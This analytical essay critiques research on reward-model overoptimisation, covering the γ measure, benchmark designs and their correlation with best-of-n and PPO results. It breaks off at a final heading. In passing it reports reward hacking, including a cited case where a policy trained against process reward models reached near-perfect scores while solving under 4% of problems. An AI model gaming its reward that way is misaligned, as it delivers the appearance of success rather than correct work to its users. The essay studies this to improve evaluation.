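The Llama values need more caution. For 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold model, the published oracle γ is 1.76 times the gold γ, apart from rounding. With the Mistral policy, this ratio ranges from 1.00 to 1.49. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to give such a constant ratio, so one set of Llama values is probably a rescaled copy of the other. Close agreement between them therefore shouldn't count as confirmation.

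### Does γ measure overoptimisation?

On the natural reading, γ measures the gap between the proxy and true reward curves, which can be large even if the true reward never falls. Suppose the true reward rises as 0.10x and the proxy as 0.20x. The area between the curves then equals the area under the true curve, so γ is exactly 1, although more optimisation keeps improving the policy. Independent noise in the proxy would have exactly this effect if it varied as much as the true reward.

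In the example with a γ of 0.55, by contrast, the true reward peaks and then declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the initial slopes mainly to noise, and the later decline mainly to solutions unlike those in the reward model's training data. Because γ adds these two effects together, a noisy but harmless reward model can rank below one that eventually makes the policy worse.

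γ also depends on the scale of the proxy's scores. Doubling every proxy score in the earlier example raises γ from 0.55 to about 2.1, even though the reward model would still select the same solutions. Gao and colleagues had a principled way to match the scales because they had trained every proxy to imitate the gold model. Public classifiers can return scores of any size, PRMs return values between 0 and 1, and the oracle reward depends only on whether the solution is right. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they put these on one scale. Fitting g is also difficult, since Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

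Both difficulties would disappear if f and g were both curves of the true reward, with f showing it when the gold model or the answer key selects the solution and g showing it when the proxy does. Kim and colleagues' description of the fitting procedure supports this reading, because the only quantity they plot is the true reward of the selected solution. The published values fit it too. A reward model that selects at random brings no improvement, so its curve would stay at zero and its γ would be 1, and the weakest models' values were about 1.

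If this second reading is correct, γ is roughly the share of the available improvement that a reward model fails to produce. That makes it a useful measure of the reward model's quality, but not quite a measure of overoptimisation. A reward model that improved the policy a great deal and then did some damage could get a much lower γ than a random scorer, which would get a γ of 1 without ever making the policy worse.

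### How much of the correlation is built in

Kim and colleagues support γ by showing that it correlates strongly with best-of-64 accuracy. They report the correlation as r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit on the other. Their published values for the Mistral policy on MATH500 give an r² of about 0.99 between oracle γ and best-of-64 accuracy.

This high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities come from the same reward models selecting solutions by the same policy to the same 500 problems. Best-of-64 accuracy is the point on the accuracy curve at x = 1.78, well inside the range that γ covers. For a curve of the form x(α − βx), the height at that point is 1.78(α − 1.78β), and the area up to 1,024 solutions is 2.97(α − 1.62β). These expressions are almost proportional, so the height at 64 solutions nearly determines the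 area under the curve. If γ compares two true-reward curves, it had to correlate strongly with best-of-64 accuracy.

This also makes it doubtful whether γ is worth computing to rank reward models. Best-of-64 selection on MATH500 takes 32,000 scores per reward model, a sixteenth as many as γ takes, and ranks the 14 models in almost the same order. The only differences are that ArmoRM moves up from ninth to seventh and the models in twelfth and thirteenth place tie.

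Gaokao-math is a better test because its problems differ from the ones used to calculate γ. It has 390 problems from China's college entrance examination, translated into English. The published values for Gaokao-math give an r² of about 0.89 between oracle γ and best-of-64 accuracy. Whatever γ measures carries over to new problems, at least when the policy and the selection method stay the same.

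### The case for γ

Kim and colleagues propose γ because final accuracy depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Best-of-n needs the reward model to rank a correct solution first, while PPO benefits more from a stable learning signal than from a perfect ranking. Accuracy also varies with the choice of algorithm and settings. A benchmark designed to predict accuracy under one method might therefore predict it poorly under another. Kim and colleagues argue that γ depends less on these choices because it reflects both how well the reward model matches the true reward and what signal it gives during optimisation.

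This argument has some merit. A whole curve gives more information than one accuracy figure, since two reward models can score the same at 64 solutions while one is still improving and the other is already declining. Kim and colleagues also found that γ correlates with accuracy after PPO, and that correlation is less built into the measure. If the relation between proxy and gold rewards is as similar across the two methods as Gao and colleagues found, a developer should also be able to learn something about training from a best-of-n measurement.

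But γ is calculated only from best-of-n, and only up to 5.93 nats. Best-of-n can only select solutions that the starting policy could already write, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually make very unusual solutions common. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested the two PRMs with the lowest oracle γ in the table, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. According to its lay summary, a policy trained to maximise such scores achieved almost perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right.

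## Which benchmark designs track overoptimisation?

Calculating γ takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that needed less and would give much the same information. They built sixteen benchmarks from the MATH500 problems, tested the same 14 reward models on each, and calculated r² between the benchmark scores and γ.

The designs differ in where the correct and wrong solutions come from and in how a reward model's scores are converted into a benchmark result. The correct solutions are human reference solutions, GPT-4o's rewrites of them, GPT-4o's own solutions in three styles, or solutions drawn at random from a pool of about a dozen language models. The wrong solutions come from the unaligned GPT-4 that RewardBench used, another single model, GPT-4o in three styles, or random draws from the same pool.

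One of the problems is to find the smallest positive integer k that makes 240k a perfect cube. Since 240 = 2⁴ × 3 × 5 and every exponent in a perfect cube is a multiple of three, the answer is k = 2² × 3² × 5² = 900. The models in the study got this wrong in several importantly different ways.

### Scoring rules and chance levels

Kim and colleagues used two scoring rules. The strict rule extends one-to-many accuracy to several correct solutions, and gives credit for a problem only if every chosen solution outscores every rejected one. The matrix score gives partial credit. With n chosen and m rejected solutions, it is the share of the n × m possible comparisons that the reward model gets right:

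matrix score = (1/nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ r(x, yᵢ⁺) > r(x, yⱼ⁻) ]

The term in square brackets is 1 when the chosen solution yᵢ⁺ scores higher than the rejected solution yⱼ⁻ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reward model gives three correct solutions scores of 8, 6 and 3, and three wrong ones 5, 4 and 1. The first two correct solutions score higher than all three wrong ones, and the third scores higher than only one, so the matrix score is 7/9, or 78%. Under the strict rule, the model scores 0.

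Random scoring gives a matrix score of 50%, however many solutions there are. Under the strict rule, the chance level for n chosen and m rejected solutions is n!m!/(n + m)!, the probability that a random ordering puts all the chosen solutions first. That is 50% for one of each, 10% for one chosen and nine rejected, and 5% for three of each. Scores from different designs therefore can't be compared directly. On identical sets of three correct and three wrong solutions, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, the reward model with the lowest γ, got 79.7% under the matrix score and 39.4% under the strict rule.

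### The correlations

The table shows r² with oracle γ for half of the designs. The first row reproduces the mathematics part of RewardBench, and the row with nine rejected solutions has the format of RewardMATH. The row with GPT-4o's solutions in three styles follows RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark.

| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | Scoring rule | Chance level | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama3-8B-Instruct |
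|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 50% | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 50% | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| Human | One from a random model | One pair | 50% | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 50% | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | Matrix | 50% | 0.408 | 0.318 |
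| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Strict | 10% | 0.936 | 0.804 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Strict | 5% | 0.943 | 0.841 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Matrix | 50% | 0.892 | 0.711 |

The designs rank in the same order for both policies, although the correlations are lower for Llama. However, the published oracle γ for Llama appears to be a rescaled copy of its gold γ, so the agreement between policies is weaker evidence than it looks.

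Each r² is uncertain because it is based on only 14 reward models. The standard 95% interval is roughly 0.83 to 0.98 for the r² of 0.943, and 0.03 to 0.76 for the r² of 0.408. The table therefore shows that the three-against-three and one-against-nine designs are both much better than the RewardBench design, but not which of the two is better.

Two of the PRMs have a much lower γ than all the other reward models, and two such outliers can produce a high r² almost by themselves. Without them, the strict three-against-three design still has an r² of about 0.89. The design with one rewritten solution and one random wrong solution falls from 0.82 to about 0.66, so its r² depends more on those two models.

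All sixteen benchmarks also use the 500 problems on which Kim and colleagues measured γ. A reward model that happens to be good at these problems will do well on both the benchmarks and γ, so I expect somewhat lower correlations for a benchmark built from different problems.

### Why length and authorship matter

The human solution to the 240k problem has two lines. The unaligned GPT-4 solution has eight steps and reaches the wrong answer, 225, because it treats 2⁴ as 2³ and so includes no factors of 2 in k. Human solutions average 219 tokens, while machine-written ones average 407.

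Because of this difference, the reward models' ranking was almost unrelated to γ. The OpenAssistant model, which has the worst γ, scored 95.1% on the RewardBench design, while the two PRMs with the best γ scored only 79.9% and 66.4%. Another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, has a middling γ but scored 14.8%, far below chance. PRMs may be at a particular disadvantage because they score individual steps, and the human solutions omit many steps.

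When Kim and colleagues replaced the human solutions with GPT-4o's rewritten versions and changed nothing else, the OpenAssistant model fell from 95.1% to 20.2%. They take this as a sign of length bias. A model that had relied on a stylistic cue it could no longer use would have dropped to about 50%, so this one was presumably still following a stylistic cue that now favoured the wrong solutions.

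Rewriting the correct solutions raised r² only to 0.179, because the wrong solutions still all came from one model with a recognisable style. For example, GRM-Gemma-2B has the third-worst γ, but the rewriting raised its score from 66.9% to 98.4%. When the wrong solutions came from random models instead, it preferred the same rewritten solutions only 42.8% of the time. It could evidently tell GPT-4o's writing from the unaligned GPT-4's, but this didn't help it find mistakes.

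Replacing only the wrong solutions didn't help much either. When the correct solutions were written by humans and the wrong ones came from random models, r² was 0.252, since the correct solution was still usually the shorter one. r² rose to 0.820 only when Kim and colleagues replaced both. Together, the two changes raised r² by more than twice the sum of their separate effects, which makes sense if a distinctive style on either side is enough to identify the correct solution. With both changes, the OpenAssistant model scored 50.6%, about what would be expected from its γ.

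Authorship still correlates somewhat with correctness when all the solutions come from the random pool, because strong models are right more often. GPT-4o wrote 12.8% of the correct solutions in the three-against-three design and 5.7% of the wrong ones. A reward model that favoured GPT-4o's style would gain a little from this, but far less than it could from a benchmark in which one author wrote every correct solution.

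### Several wrong solutions, or one wrong solution several times

GPT-4o's wrong answer to the 240k problem was 450. It added one factor of 2 to get 2⁵, although the exponent 5 is not a multiple of three. The designs with style variations present this solution in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting, all with the same mistake. Three models from the random pool each made a different mistake: GPT-3.5 answered 120, Gemma 2 answered 225 and WizardMath answered 3.

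These sets give very different results when a reward model has to score the rewritten human solution above all the wrong ones. The r² is 0.214 with three versions of GPT-4o's mistake, compared with 0.915 with three wrong solutions from random models and 0.820 with just one. Increasing the number of these solutions from three to nine raises r² by only 0.02 for the Mistral policy and 0.06 for Llama.

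Kim and colleagues also measured how much the solutions differed in content. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and defined diversity as 1 minus the similarity between embeddings. Wrong solutions from random models had a diversity of 0.0265, nearly five times the 0.0056 for style variations. The gap was much smaller for correct solutions (0.0151 against 0.0107), presumably because there are fewer ways to solve a problem correctly than incorrectly.

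When all the wrong solutions come from one model, the results depend heavily on which model it is, even among models less unusual than the unaligned GPT-4. Against the rewritten human solutions, r² was 0.497 when the wrong solutions came from Gemma 2, 0.683 with Qwen1.5, 0.703 with a small DeepSeek model and 0.752 with Mixtral. A benchmark builder could not know in advance which of these to choose. The random mixture did better than any of them, with an r² of 0.820, and a second random draw gave 0.819.

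This is probably because each model's mistakes are hard for some reward models to detect and easy for others. One PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data set preferred the correct solution to Qwen1.5's wrong one 67.4% of the time, but to Gemma 2's only 25.9% of the time. A benchmark that took its wrong solutions from only one of these models would have made this PRM look either decent or terrible. Part of the gap may exist because Gemma 2 is the stronger model and so is likely to fail mainly on harder problems.

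### Does the strict rule track γ better?

On the same sets of three correct and three wrong solutions, the strict rule has an r² of 0.943 and the matrix score has an r² of 0.892. Kim and colleagues conclude that the strict rule captures overoptimisation better, which is plausible because γ comes from best-of-n sampling. Both best-of-n and the strict rule penalise a reward model for overrating a single wrong solution, whereas averaging in the matrix score dilutes the effect of that error.

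But the advantage almost disappears if the aim is only to rank the reward models. The rank correlation between the published scores and γ is 0.96 under the strict rule and 0.95 under the matrix score. The two rules differ mainly in how they space out the best models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which has a much lower γ than Internlm2-7b-reward, leads it by 8 points under the strict rule but by only 3 under the matrix score. This makes the relation between the matrix score and γ more curved, which lowers r² because r² measures only how well a straight line fits.

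Kim and colleagues also compared the two rules on one correct solution against nine wrong ones, and reported an r² of 0.936 for the strict rule and 0.854 for the matrix score. The second value is doubtful. With one correct solution, the matrix score is the average pairwise accuracy, so it should be close to the accuracy on a single random pair. But for all 14 reward models, the published score is 15 to 26 points lower than that accuracy. The OpenAssistant model scores 27.0%, compared with 50.6% on a single random pair. The published scores look much more like mean reciprocal ranks, for which random scoring gives about 29%, so the column may contain the wrong measure.

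### What RM-Bench was built to test

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors and whether they can ignore style. In one example, a reward model gives 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gives 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence.

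For the mathematics part, GPT-4o solved problems from MATH several times, and Liu and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Because the same model wrote both, a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger author. GPT-4o then rewrote each solution in a detailed plain-text version and a concise version. Correct and incorrect solutions have almost the same average length within each style (319 and 321 tokens for concise, 500 and 504 for detailed plain text, and 720 for both with Markdown), so length is of little use in telling them apart.

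Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine results per problem, which Liu and colleagues divide into three groups. Normal accuracy covers pairs in the same style, easy accuracy covers pairs in which the correct solution has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers pairs in which the incorrect solution does. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate solution, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on the easy pairs, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as random scoring, so a preference for one style does not raise the matrix score.

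The top-ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 89.0% on the easy pairs, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. It scored only 28.4% on the hard mathematics pairs. Formatting can evidently influence many reward models that seem to recognise correct answers.

The narrow range of content in the RM-Bench design explains its low r² with γ (0.408) better than the differences in style do. When Kim and colleagues kept only the comparisons within the same style, r² fell to 0.340. When they kept the matrix score but replaced GPT-4o's wrong solutions with three from random models, r² rose from 0.408 to 0.678. Replacing the correct solutions as well raised it to 0.892. With the Llama policy, nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the wrong solutions.

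The value of 0.408 also applies to Kim and colleagues' reconstruction, not to RM-Bench itself. There, the concise and detailed versions of the wrong solutions are similar in length, while those of the correct solutions differ noticeably, so the lengths match less well than in the original. Two reward models account for much of the low correlation. Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward scores well despite its very poor γ, and ReasonEval-7B scores lowest despite an average γ. Without these two models, r² would be about 0.65.

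RM-Bench's published top 20 includes four of the 14 reward models, and its mathematics scores rank these four in the same order as their γ. This is only weak evidence for RM-Bench, since the reconstruction also ranks them in nearly that order.

RM-Bench may still be a good test of resistance to style despite its low correlation with γ. In best-of-n, the candidates are similar in style, so a reward model's bias towards headings seldom affects which one is selected, but in reinforcement learning the policy can learn to add headings. A reward model with a good γ might therefore still be easy to exploit during training, and the hard pairs in RM-Bench could reveal this.

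Liu and colleagues found some evidence that RM-Bench scores correlate with the results of training. For policies trained by PPO against four reward models, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Its p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That is about what 12 data points would give, probably the four reward models on each of mathematics, code and safety. These points aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

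### Code and safety

Kim and colleagues then tried their benchmark design outside mathematics. They collected three correct and three incorrect responses per problem from several models and used the matrix score. They tested nine classifiers and compared the benchmark scores with the results of best-of-16 sampling from Llama3-8B-Instruct, rather than with γ. Sixteen samples amount to a divergence of only 1.8 nats, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavier optimisation.

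The code benchmark and the best-of-16 test used different collections of programming problems, and in both, correctness was determined by running the programs. The code benchmark's scores correlated more strongly with the best-of-16 results than RewardBench's or RM-Bench's did, in both r² and rank correlation. This suggests that the new design also works in another field where correctness is easy to check.

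The safety results are much weaker. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy correctly refused harmful requests and complied with harmless ones on 200 prompts. The new design's r² was not significant, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the unreliability of a language model as judge. They instead emphasise its rank correlation, which was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative. But with nine reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the benchmark responses, so its mistakes could make the benchmark and the test agree more than they should.

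Kim and colleagues say these experiments confirm that their findings generalise beyond mathematics. I think the claim is fair for code, but the safety experiment is too small and too dependent on one judge to support it.

### Should the solutions come from the policy itself?

Kim and colleagues measured γ on two policies, neither of which contributed solutions to the random pool. The benchmarks still tracked γ well, so solutions from a mixture of other models can substitute for the policy's own, at least under best-of-n. The pool's variety may not be the only reason. Both policies are small, and the pool includes several small models whose mistakes may resemble the policies' mistakes more than GPT-4o's do. The experiments don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of this resemblance.

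There is a theoretical case for resemblance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which errors in a reward affect training by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. Suppose the proxy and the true reward disagree only on a set of outputs Z. They prove that training on either reward leads to nearly the same policy, with a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of at most ε up to time T, provided that

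π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / ( Δ · exp(10B²T) )

Here π₀(Z) is the probability that the starting policy produces an output in Z, Δ is the largest disagreement between the two rewards, and B is the greatest length of the vectors that represent the outputs. If the policy would almost never write a particular wrong solution, the reward model's score for it has little effect on training, but a benchmark that includes the solution still counts any error in that score.

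The condition becomes stricter quickly as training continues. If B is 1, each unit of time reduces the permitted probability by a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore strong early in training but soon becomes too weak to rule out reward hacking through solutions that were rare at the start. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a real language model.

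Shang and colleagues used the theory to design versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is to a given policy. These usually correlated better with the policy's performance after training than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Most public benchmarks still use a fixed pool of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes responses from 20 models and, in most subjects, sets one correct response against three incorrect ones, so chance accuracy is 25%. Its 183 mathematics questions come from real users and, unlike the MATH problems, had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. This design avoids the original RewardBench's problem of taking all its rejected solutions from a single source. But Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model can train a policy badly if the two come from different base models,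 and a fixed pool gives a reward model the same score whichever policy it will train.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used the policy's own outputs to try to predict the effect of changing the reward model partway through training. They drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current policy and scored them with both the old and the new reward model. For each response, they also calculated the gap between its proxy reward and its gold reward. Their forecast is the covariance, within each prompt, between this gap and the change in score. If the new reward model raises the scores mainly of responses with a large gap, the policy should move towards such responses and overoptimisation should get worse.

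For six artificially modified reward models, the forecast ranking of changes in the gap closely matched the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30 of training, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the observed ranking had largely reversed and the correlation was −0.77, so a short training run would have been misleading too. But the predicted order still held at step 200 when the developers replaced the reward model with one of three others that were trained on more data or built on a different base model.

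The reversal seems related to how far the policy moved, and Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint. The same advice would apply to a mathematics benchmark built from the policy's own solutions, because those solutions would become less representative as training changed the policy. The experiments used general chat prompts and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. In mathematics, the answer key could replace the gold reward, which would make the test simpler and more reliable.

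Solutions from other models can sometimes be enough. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a language-model judge's scores on answers from four other models, froze the judge, and trained Qwen3-1.7B against it. All 25,600 answers in each run were checked against an answer key. The gap between reward and correctness stayed flat throughout, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's accuracy. However, a policy this small may not have changed enough during training to produce answers that the judge overrates.

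## Does a benchmark that tracks overoptimisation also predict the trained policy?

A low γ is useful to a developer choosing a reward model only if it helps produce an accurate policy. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured the policy's accuracy after optimisation and compared it with γ and the scores on their sixteen benchmark designs.

They optimised the same two policies with best-of-n and with PPO. For best-of-n, each of the 14 reward models picked one of 64 solutions to every problem in MATH500 and in Gaokao-math, the set of 390 Chinese exam problems. For PPO, they trained the policies on 30,000 problems from MetaMATH, the dataset already used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, and tested them only on MATH500.

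PPO takes much more computation, so they could not run it with every reward model. MetaMATH-Mistral-7B trained against seven classifiers and three PRMs. Llama3-8B-Instruct trained against all nine classifiers but no PRMs, because a PRM needs a solution that divides cleanly into steps and Llama's output was hard to control. These are the results for the ten reward models that trained the Mistral policy:

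| Reward model | Best-of-64, MATH500 (Mistral) | Best-of-64, Gaokao-math (Mistral) | PPO, MATH500 (Mistral) | PPO, MATH500 (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 52.8% | 22.3% | 30.2% | – |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 28.2% | 29.4% | – |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 46.0% | 20.8% | 29.4% | 28.9% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 35.6% | 12.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 14.6% | 28.8% | 28.5% |
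| GRM-llama3-8B | 39.6% | 16.7% | 28.0% | 27.8% |
| Llemma-7b PRM | 32.2% | 10.5% | 27.4% | – |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 37.8% | 13.3% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward | 29.6% | 11.8% | 26.8% | 25.6% |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 26.2% | 8.2% | 26.0% | 25.2% |

Depending on the reward model, MATH500 scores range from 26.2% to 56.2% under best-of-n, but only from 26.0% to 30.2% under PPO. A straight-line fit through the ten Mistral results suggests that an extra 10 points under best-of-n corresponds to only about 1.2 extra points under PPO.

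Part of the reason is that best-of-n uses the reward model during the test. The policy gets 64 attempts at each problem, and a good reward model picks out a correct one. After PPO, the policy answers by itself, so the reward model helps only through what the policy learned in training. The training was also gentle, with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷, a KL penalty and a dataset the policy had already seen. These runs were far from the collapse in *Reward Under Attack*, where a policy trained against PRMs solved less than 4% of the mathematics problems.

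### Did PPO help or hurt?

Kim and colleagues don't give each policy's accuracy before PPO, so their results alone don't show whether PPO improved it. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the same Mistral policy and got 28.6% on the full MATH test set. They also found that MATH500 gives similar results to the full set. Compared with 28.6%, five of the ten reward models improved the policy by up to 1.6 points, and the other five made it worse by up to 2.6 points.

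In *Math-Shepherd*, PPO on this policy, with the same learning rate and a similar KL penalty, reached 31.3% with an outcome reward model and 33.0% with a PRM that gave a reward after every step. Both results are better than any of the ten above, so more improvement was possible.

The 28.6% comes from greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most probable next token. Kim and colleagues don't specify which decoding method their trained policies used, and that can affect the score more than the choice of reward model does. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), the general-purpose Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on MATH with greedy decoding but only 48.3% with random sampling at a temperature of 1. The version trained for mathematics dropped less, from 75.3% to 72.1%.

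If Kim and colleagues sampled the answers, the correct starting accuracy is probably about 26%. The OpenAssistant model's γ is almost exactly 1, so it most likely selected solutions no better than chance, and 26.2% of its selections were correct. Measured from that starting point, nine of the ten reward models improved the policy, and the OpenAssistant model barely changed it. The published numbers are therefore consistent with either half the reward models or none of them having made the policy worse.

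The Llama policy has the same problem. Microsoft Azure's model page *Meta Llama 3 8B* lists 30.0% accuracy on MATH, higher than all nine results after PPO (25.2% to 29.4%). But that test included four worked examples in the prompt, which may have made it easier.

The correlations don't depend on the starting accuracy, because subtracting the same number from every result leaves r² unchanged. But without the starting accuracy, a developer can't tell whether a low benchmark score means that training against that reward model will make the policy worse or only improve it slightly.

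### Strict scores for best-of-n, average scores for PPO

Kim and colleagues found that scores under the strict rule correlate strongly with best-of-n results but less strongly with PPO results. They attribute the weaker correlation to PPO needing a stable learning signal more than an exact ranking.

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a problem. Four are correct and score 0.7, three are wrong and score 0.2, and one is wrong but scores 0.9. Best-of-n returns the wrong solution that scored 0.9, so the reward model gets no credit under the strict rule. The matrix score is 75%, because the correct solutions win 12 of the 16 comparisons. In PPO, the average score of about 0.54 is roughly the baseline, so an update makes all four correct solutions more probable and three of the wrong ones less probable. The update also reinforces the overrated solution, but on balance the policy improves.

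This improvement may not last. With more training, the policy should eventually concentrate on the overrated solution, because that solution gets the highest reward. A single overrated solution could then matter as much as it does in best-of-n, so the matrix score suits PPO only while training is light, as it was in these experiments.

The values below are r² for each benchmark design and each use of the reward models. They are calculated from Kim and colleagues' published tables, and the paper doesn't print them in this form. The best-of-n columns cover 14 reward models, and the PPO columns cover ten for Mistral and nine for Llama.

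| Benchmark design | Best-of-64, Gaokao (Mistral) | Best-of-64, Gaokao (Llama) | PPO (Mistral) | PPO (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench design | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Three against three, strict | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Three against three, matrix | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

This is the pattern Kim and colleagues describe, and the two lower rows are a fair comparison because they use the same solutions. But for the Mistral policy, the rank correlation with PPO accuracy is 0.92 under both rules, so neither rule ranks the reward models better than the other.

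As with γ, the difference in r² comes from how the scores are spaced. The three best reward models produced policies within 0.8 points of each other after PPO. Their matrix scores are also close (79.7%, 78.5% and 76.4%), but their strict scores are further apart (39.4%, 34.1% and 31.3%), so a straight line fits the matrix scores better. This could be because PPO depends on the average comparison, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or just because a better reward model can add little more when PPO is gentle.

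The strict rule's advantage under best-of-n is more robust. When the two best PRMs are left out, its r² on Gaokao-math with the Mistral policy is still 0.88 against 0.71.

### The Goodhart argument

Kim and colleagues plotted each of the sixteen designs' correlation with γ against its correlation with accuracy after PPO. Designs that track γ better generally predict accuracy after PPO better, but among those that track γ best, the correlation with PPO accuracy seems to decline. They point out that one design with an r² of nearly 0.9 against γ reaches only 0.74 against PPO accuracy, while another exceeds 0.83.

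They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which γ stops being a useful measure once it becomes a target. They suggest that γ depends on choices such as the training algorithm and its settings, so a benchmark built to match γ perfectly might be valid for only one setup. They advise monitoring a benchmark's correlation with γ but not maximising it.

The values below are for the main designs with the Mistral policy. The correlations with γ are as published and cover 14 reward models, while those with PPO are calculated from the tables and cover ten.

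| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | Scoring rule | r² with γ | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.032 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | Matrix | 0.408 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | Three from random models | Matrix | 0.678 | 0.75 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.820 | 0.73 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Matrix | 0.892 | 0.83 |
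| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Strict | 0.915 | 0.74 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Strict | 0.936 | 0.67 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Strict | 0.943 | 0.74 |

The rise over the first three rows is large. The decline at the end depends on a single design, which uses a matrix score and has an r² of 0.83 with PPO. Without it, the correlations with PPO in the last six rows lie between 0.67 and 0.75, with no clear trend. That design is also an odd example of the benefits of not tracking γ too closely, since its r² with γ is 0.892.

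A simpler explanation for why the correlations level off at about 0.75 is that γ itself has an r² of 0.75 with PPO accuracy over the same ten reward models. A benchmark that reproduced γ perfectly would have the same r², and the strict three-against-three design, which comes closest to γ, has 0.74. A benchmark could do better only by measuring something that matters in PPO and that γ misses, or by chance with these ten reward models. With the Llama policy, γ and the matrix design both have an r² of 0.82 with PPO accuracy, so the matrix design shows no advantage over γ there.

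Kim and colleagues compared sixteen fixed designs and did not adjust any of them to raise its correlation with γ, so this isn't quite a case of Goodhart's law, which concerns what happens when people optimise for a measure. A benchmark builder who tried hundreds of variants and kept the one that correlated best with γ might well run into the problem they describe, but the experiment doesn't test this.

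I still think their advice is right. γ is an imperfect proxy for the final policy's accuracy, so raising a benchmark's r² with γ from 0.89 to 0.94 is not worth much effort.

### How much ten reward models can show

The r² of 0.75 between γ and PPO accuracy is itself very uncertain. Fisher's method for finding a confidence interval converts the correlation r to

z = ½ log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n reward models. Ignoring the sign, r is 0.87 here, so z is 1.32 with a standard error of 0.38. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.58 to 2.06, and converting back gives an r² anywhere from 0.27 to 0.94. γ could be a mediocre predictor of accuracy after PPO or an excellent one.

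An interval this wide easily includes both 0.74 and 0.83, but that alone doesn't settle whether the two designs differ. They share the same ten reward models and PPO results, so some of the error is common to both. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that have a variable in common, accounts for this. It gives a p-value of about 0.34, so a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if the two designs predicted PPO equally well.

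The PPO accuracies also contain error. For a policy that gets 28% of 500 problems right, the standard error is

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 500) ≈ 0.020

or 2 percentage points, about half of the whole range from the worst PPO result to the best. This overstates the noise in comparisons between policies, because they all answered the same 500 problems, and an unusually hard set would lower every result. If two policies differed in whether they got the answer right on 10% of the problems, for example, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.4 points. The gap of 4.2 points between the best and worst policies is then probably real. The gap between 29.4% and 29.2%, which is one problem, is not worth interpreting.

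Small changes like this affect the Goodhart argument. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM has the highest strict score, but its policy only tied for second after PPO. If that policy had solved four more of the 500 problems, it would have tied for first. The r² with PPO results would then have risen from 0.74 to 0.82 for the strict design and from 0.83 to 0.86 for the matrix design, narrowing the gap between them from 0.09 to 0.04.

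Training adds another source of error because PPO samples solutions at random, so two runs with the same reward model can produce policies that differ in accuracy. Kim and colleagues report one result per reward model and no repeat runs, which leaves the size of this effect unknown. A few of the Llama results may be averages, since an accuracy such as 28.5% is impossible in a single pass through 500 problems, but Kim and colleagues don't explain them.

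Testing more reward models would improve the estimate most, but even with 30, the 95% interval around an r² of 0.75 would run from about 0.54 to 0.87. Repeating each PPO run a few times and testing on several thousand problems would reduce the other errors and take fewer resources than training new reward models.

### One set of problems in three roles

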